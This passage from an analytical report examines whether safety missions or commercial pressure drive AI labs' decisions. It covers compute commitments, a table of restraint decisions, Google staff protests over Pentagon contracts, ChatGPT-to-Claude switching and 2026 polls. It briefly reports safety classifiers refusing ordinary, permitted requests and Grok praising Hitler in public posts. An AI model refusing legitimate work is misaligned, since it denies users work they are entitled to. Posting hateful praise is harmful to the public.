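Longer pauses will be harder to afford. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $750 billion to $800 billion on computing, or 11 to 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mills reports that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Mowshowitz's figures show the company has $131 billion in hand, so it can pay for a short delay. But if it had to stop selling for a year because a model was dangerous, it would still have to pay for the computing. Anthropic admits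 that because its success depends on having the best models, their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

OpenAI has published no comparable document, though Parekh expects it to list its shares next year. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, which fits the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. But it did not make that statement to investors who were relying on it to buy shares. In a prospectus, OpenAI would have to explain to investors what such delays cost.

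### Do customers pay for safety?

At a WIRED event in December 2025, Daniela Amodei argued that safety is good for business. She said that no customer asks for a less safe product, and she compared Anthropic's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. If safety always helped sales, a lab's restraint could be explained by commercial motives alone, and would be weak evidence that its mission affects its decisions.

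Some kinds of safety help a lab sell its models. A business will pay for a model that follows instructions, admits mistakes and leaves other people's files alone, because it suffers when the model doesn't. But the business gains very little from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus, and it loses something whenever the filter blocks an innocent request. If the lab slows its releases, the business also waits longer for a better tool.

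In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, a version of its classifiers for blocking dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A customer that sends ten million ordinary requests a month would see about 38,000 more refusals. A rival without the filter could offer a cheaper product that refuses fewer of these requests. Some buyers may see such filters as a sign of a careful supplier, but that alone seems unlikely to make up for the added expense and refusals.

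Customers' behaviour suggests they care most about quality. Anthropic came top of the AI Safety Index in July 2026, then had what Mowshowitz considers a disappointing quarter, with revenue up 45%. He blames unpopular versions of its Opus model, problems over data retention and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. These have little to do with the company's standing on safety. A reputation for safety may help a company win some contracts, but a poor one does not rule them out. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced its award to xAI within a week of xAI's Grok praising Hitler in public posts.

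The chemical industry's record on accidents and pollution showed the same division. Asking what a competent lab with no safety mission would have done helps to judge what the mission adds.

| Decision | What a purely commercial lab would probably have done | What is left for the mission to explain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The same, or released it with warnings | Little, except perhaps how strict the standard was |
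| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Limited the worst misuse, then sold to those who paid most | The preference for organisations that would repair software |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned firms | Barred AI developers and kept other customers | The breadth of the rule, though politics may also explain it |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment | Sought it earlier, with fewer reservations | The initial reluctance and the limits on control |
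| OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power | Promised less, or nothing | The promise, but not its failure to keep it |
| Google and xAI publish safety reports late | The same | Nothing |
| Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks | Trained it on schedule | Most of the delay, unless it was a bid for favourable regulation |

The six-week delay and the choice of customers for Mythos are the hardest decisions to explain without the mission. Both went beyond what buyers were asking for, and no existing promise required either. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision was probably good for safety too, but it is weaker evidence of the mission's influence because the model's faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers.

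These cases are a biased sample, so counting the known cases on each side does not show how often companies put safety ahead of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic announced or confirmed every act of restraint in the table, whereas the Gulf message leaked, unnamed insiders described the missing computing power, and outsiders noticed the late reports. Companies have reason to publicise restraint that flatters them and to hide a release that went ahead over a tester's objections. They may also keep some restraint quiet, because announcing an abandoned product can tell rivals what is possible. For instance, the public still does not know which models OpenAI's safety committee delayed.

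## Pressure from employees, customers and the public

Employees, customers and voters can penalize a lab for dropping a promise, even when its directors are willing to drop it. In the theory of commitment, this penalty is R, the trust, staff and sales that a company loses if outsiders notice. Google's employees have protested twice against AI work for the Pentagon, eight years apart and with opposite results, so comparing the two protests may help show what makes this pressure effective.

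### Two protests at Google

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage to help the Pentagon find targets, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that managers resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract, and stayed wary of defence work afterwards. The employees changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon continued without the company and in 2026 used Palantir's Maven system in the war with Iran.

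On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Google's chief executive to refuse all classified work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), they argued that nobody at Google could check whether the Pentagon was using Gemini on a classified network to profile people or target civilians. The organisers said Google had proposed contract wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They thought Google could not enforce such wording, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

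Google signed the deal within a day. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. A Google DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that the letter later collected about a thousand signatures, but in early May it was still almost the only organised protest. The researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

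The 2018 petition had more than six times as many signatures as the 2026 letter had when Google signed the deal. The 2018 protesters' demand was also easier to grant, since a company can let a contract run out without openly refusing the customer. They had time to build support before the renewal, whereas the 2026 letter became public only when the deal was nearly done. Some staff had started opposing the deal earlier. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this".

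### Why the second protest failed

Former and current employees mostly blame the labour market. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies now hope AI will replace some engineers. She added that after Maven, Google shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise.

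This is a good explanation for the smaller number of signatures. It is less convincing for the AI researchers who signed, because rival labs compete to hire them. Employees with other job options can influence a company, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when their threat to leave for Microsoft helped force the board to take Altman back. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so the 600 signatures came from less than 1% of them. The published passages of their letter warn of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation" but do not threaten a walkout.

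Google also had more government business to lose than in 2018, but it had the same business at stake in February 2026, when it withdrew from the drone-swarm contest. Evidently, money alone was not enough to make it accept everything the Pentagon wanted.

OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the same term by April, so Google's managers could argue that refusing was pointless. They could have argued much the same in 2018, since other companies were able to take over Maven, but Google left anyway. The rivals' acceptance did change how the decision looked, because after two competitors had signed, refusing would have drawn more attention than accepting.

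By 2026, it had become more dangerous for a company to stand out by refusing the government. When Google refused in 2018, it lost a contract and some goodwill in Washington. By April 2026 the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Nolan notes that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing. This explanation best fits the timing of Google's two decisions in 2026, but it is incomplete because Google had been rebuilding its military business for years. Google already wanted the deal, and the threat probably made it quicker to sign and less inclined to hold out for firm limits.

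Google's deletion of its pledge on weapons and surveillance is the weakest explanation for the protest's failure. The deletion took a useful argument away from the protesters, but the 2018 protesters had won without a pledge, since Google wrote it in response to them. The deletion looks more like a sign that management had changed its mind than a separate cause of the failure.

There were only two protests, and they differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate one cause. Most likely, the punishment of Anthropic made refusing riskier, and the staff were easier to ignore because they were less organised.

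### Letters across company lines

Two months before the Google deal, employees used an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" to ask the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. This was a sensible answer to the replacement argument, which fails if the rivals refuse too.

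The letter gained signatories quickly. An early count by The Decoder found nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total above 200 on 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its agreement. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories had given their names. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

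More than 100 of Google's AI staff also asked for the same red lines in a letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes further letters from workers and organisers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft still signed agreements with the Pentagon.

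People choose whether to sign such letters, so even 900 signatures are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. Signing also carries fairly little risk, particularly for those who stay anonymous. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice and better evidence of conviction, but few people did it. Fortune reported that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its work on hardware and robotics. Her departure was a much smaller loss than the mass exodus that OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

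OpenAI improved its terms on 2 March, three days after announcing them. Employees, users, lawyers and journalists were all attacking the agreement in those three days, so the timing alone doesn't show how much influence each group had. The content of the change is better evidence. The employees' letter had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands, which it did not do. The new clauses dealt with purchased data, the gap that outside critics had found. Staff anger may well have made Altman readier to reopen the contract, while the critics probably determined what he asked for. Kalinowski's resignation probably wasn't a cause, since it was reported after the amendment.

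Google's staff may have had a similar but smaller success. They asked for red lines in February, and by April Google had proposed wording on both subjects. The signed contract reportedly mentions both, but only in advisory language.

### Customers who switched to Claude

Customers reacted at least as fast as employees. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) has the most detailed figures, which come from Sensor Tower, a company that sells estimates of app use.

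| Measure, United States | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Removals of the ChatGPT app | Up 295% in a day | Saturday 28 February |
| ChatGPT downloads | Down 13%, then 5% | 28 February and 1 March |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% in a day | 28 February |
| Claude downloads | Up 37%, then 51% | 27 and 28 February |
| Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app | Up 28%, then 25% | 27 and 28 February |

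Nearly four times as many people removed ChatGPT as on the day before, a rise of 295%. Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60%. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time.

These percentages look less dramatic given that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily American users grew by about 27% over the three days from 27 February. If the 60-to-1 ratio also holds for daily American users, and every new Claude user had given up ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of those users. Its daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so most of that fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Visits to its website fell more, by 17% from the week before.

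Some of Claude's rise came before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The app climbed from 124th in Apple's American store on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting users import their saved memory. The jump in removals of ChatGPT is harder to explain without the Pentagon deal. It began the day after OpenAI announced the agreement, and removals rose again on 3 March even though OpenAI had amended the terms by then.

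Whether the shift lasted is unknown. Lee's figures end on 3 March, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Users who removed an app may also have kept their subscriptions, and the subscription revenue figures cover only Claude. Anthropic's disappointing quarter later in the year suggests that many customers were again choosing mainly on quality.

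OpenAI's deal embarrassed the company, and the embarrassment probably helped produce better terms. Google suffered much less embarrassment over a deal with worse terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's agreement had drawn less debate than OpenAI's. The Google DeepMind researcher suspected that the company was hoping people had "moved on". If so, the backlash against a lab that breaks with public expectations depends heavily on whether people are watching, and a lab can reduce it by letting a competitor sign first.

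### What Americans tell pollsters

Several pollsters asked Americans about the dispute within about two weeks. The first was Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a survey for a technology-policy think tank, on 25 February. The Economist/YouGov (2026), Data for Progress (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in March, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

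| Poll and sample | What it asked | Company's side | Government's side | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February, 1,976 adults | Whether companies "have a responsibility to set limits" on use, even if the government disagrees | 67% | Not given | Not given |
| The same survey | Whether AI companies may restrict use or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | Remainder not given |
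| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | Whether companies "should be able to restrict" military use, or the military may use AI "any way it wants" | 44% | 25% | 32% not sure |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Who should decide if a company objects to a military use | 42% | 17% | 23% want a compromise |
| Data for Progress, 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to "compel" unrestricted access "for use in military operations" | 53% | 39% | 9% don't know |
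| The same survey | The same, "for use in analyzing citizens' personal data" | 66% | 29% | 6% don't know |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What the government should do if a company refuses these two uses | 41% would negotiate | 12% would require them and 16% would ban the company | 31% not sure |

More people took the company's side than the government's in every poll. That finding is fairly robust, given how much the questions varied, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the wording. In Morning Consult's sample, support for company limits was 67% when the question mentioned no trade-off and 53% when it set those limits against the military's access.

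Opposition to compelling a company also depends on the use. Data for Progress asked about each use in almost the same words, and opposition was 13 points higher for personal data than for military operations. But the introduction to the military question began with the need to keep an advantage over China and Russia, while the other introduction listed location tracking, web browsing and phone records. The gap therefore reflects both what people think of the two uses and how the pollster presented them.

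Poll results on AI surveillance can depend heavily on how the question is worded, so a lab can cite public support whether it signs a contract or refuses one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March and found 45% in favour of the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% against. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", 24% said yes and 62% said no.

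Some people also agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the same poll, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", but 29% agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to decide on their own when to take a life. Those figures total 104%, so at least 4% of the sample must have agreed with both. The group behind the poll was not neutral. Its president, Brad Carson, had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation of Anthropic, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026).

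Americans' views on autonomous weapons depend on what other countries do. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 39% supported developing them and 48% opposed it. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. Public opposition, like the labs' conditional promises, may therefore weaken when a rival goes ahead.

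The public objects most to machines that kill without a human decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026, before the dispute reached its height. The survey described six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, including the United States. Respondents were not opposed to military AI as such, and those who saw AI as beneficial were much more favourable to military uses in general. These views match Anthropic's position on weapons quite closely.

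### Whether opinion turns into pressure

A majority in a poll does not harm a lab unless people act on their opinions. On 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline, 56% of Morning Consult's sample had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many respondents probably formed their opinions while reading the question.

The public also splits by party. On the Economist's question, Democrats favoured company limits by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%, according to YouGov (2026). The split was wider when Change Research named Anthropic and Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. A lab that refuses the Pentagon will therefore please some customers and annoy others. The administration listens most to its own voters, and it has little to fear from them when it punishes a supplier.

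The people who most want limits may also be the least valuable customers. YouGov found that Americans who expect AI to harm society favour company limits by 52% to 18%, while those who expect it to do good are almost evenly split, with 40% siding with the companies and 45% with the military. Regular users of AI are more optimistic than other people. Someone who dislikes AI and has never paid for it can't punish a lab by leaving. Some customers do care, as the users who removed ChatGPT in February show, but a lab that used these polls to forecast lost sales would probably overestimate them.
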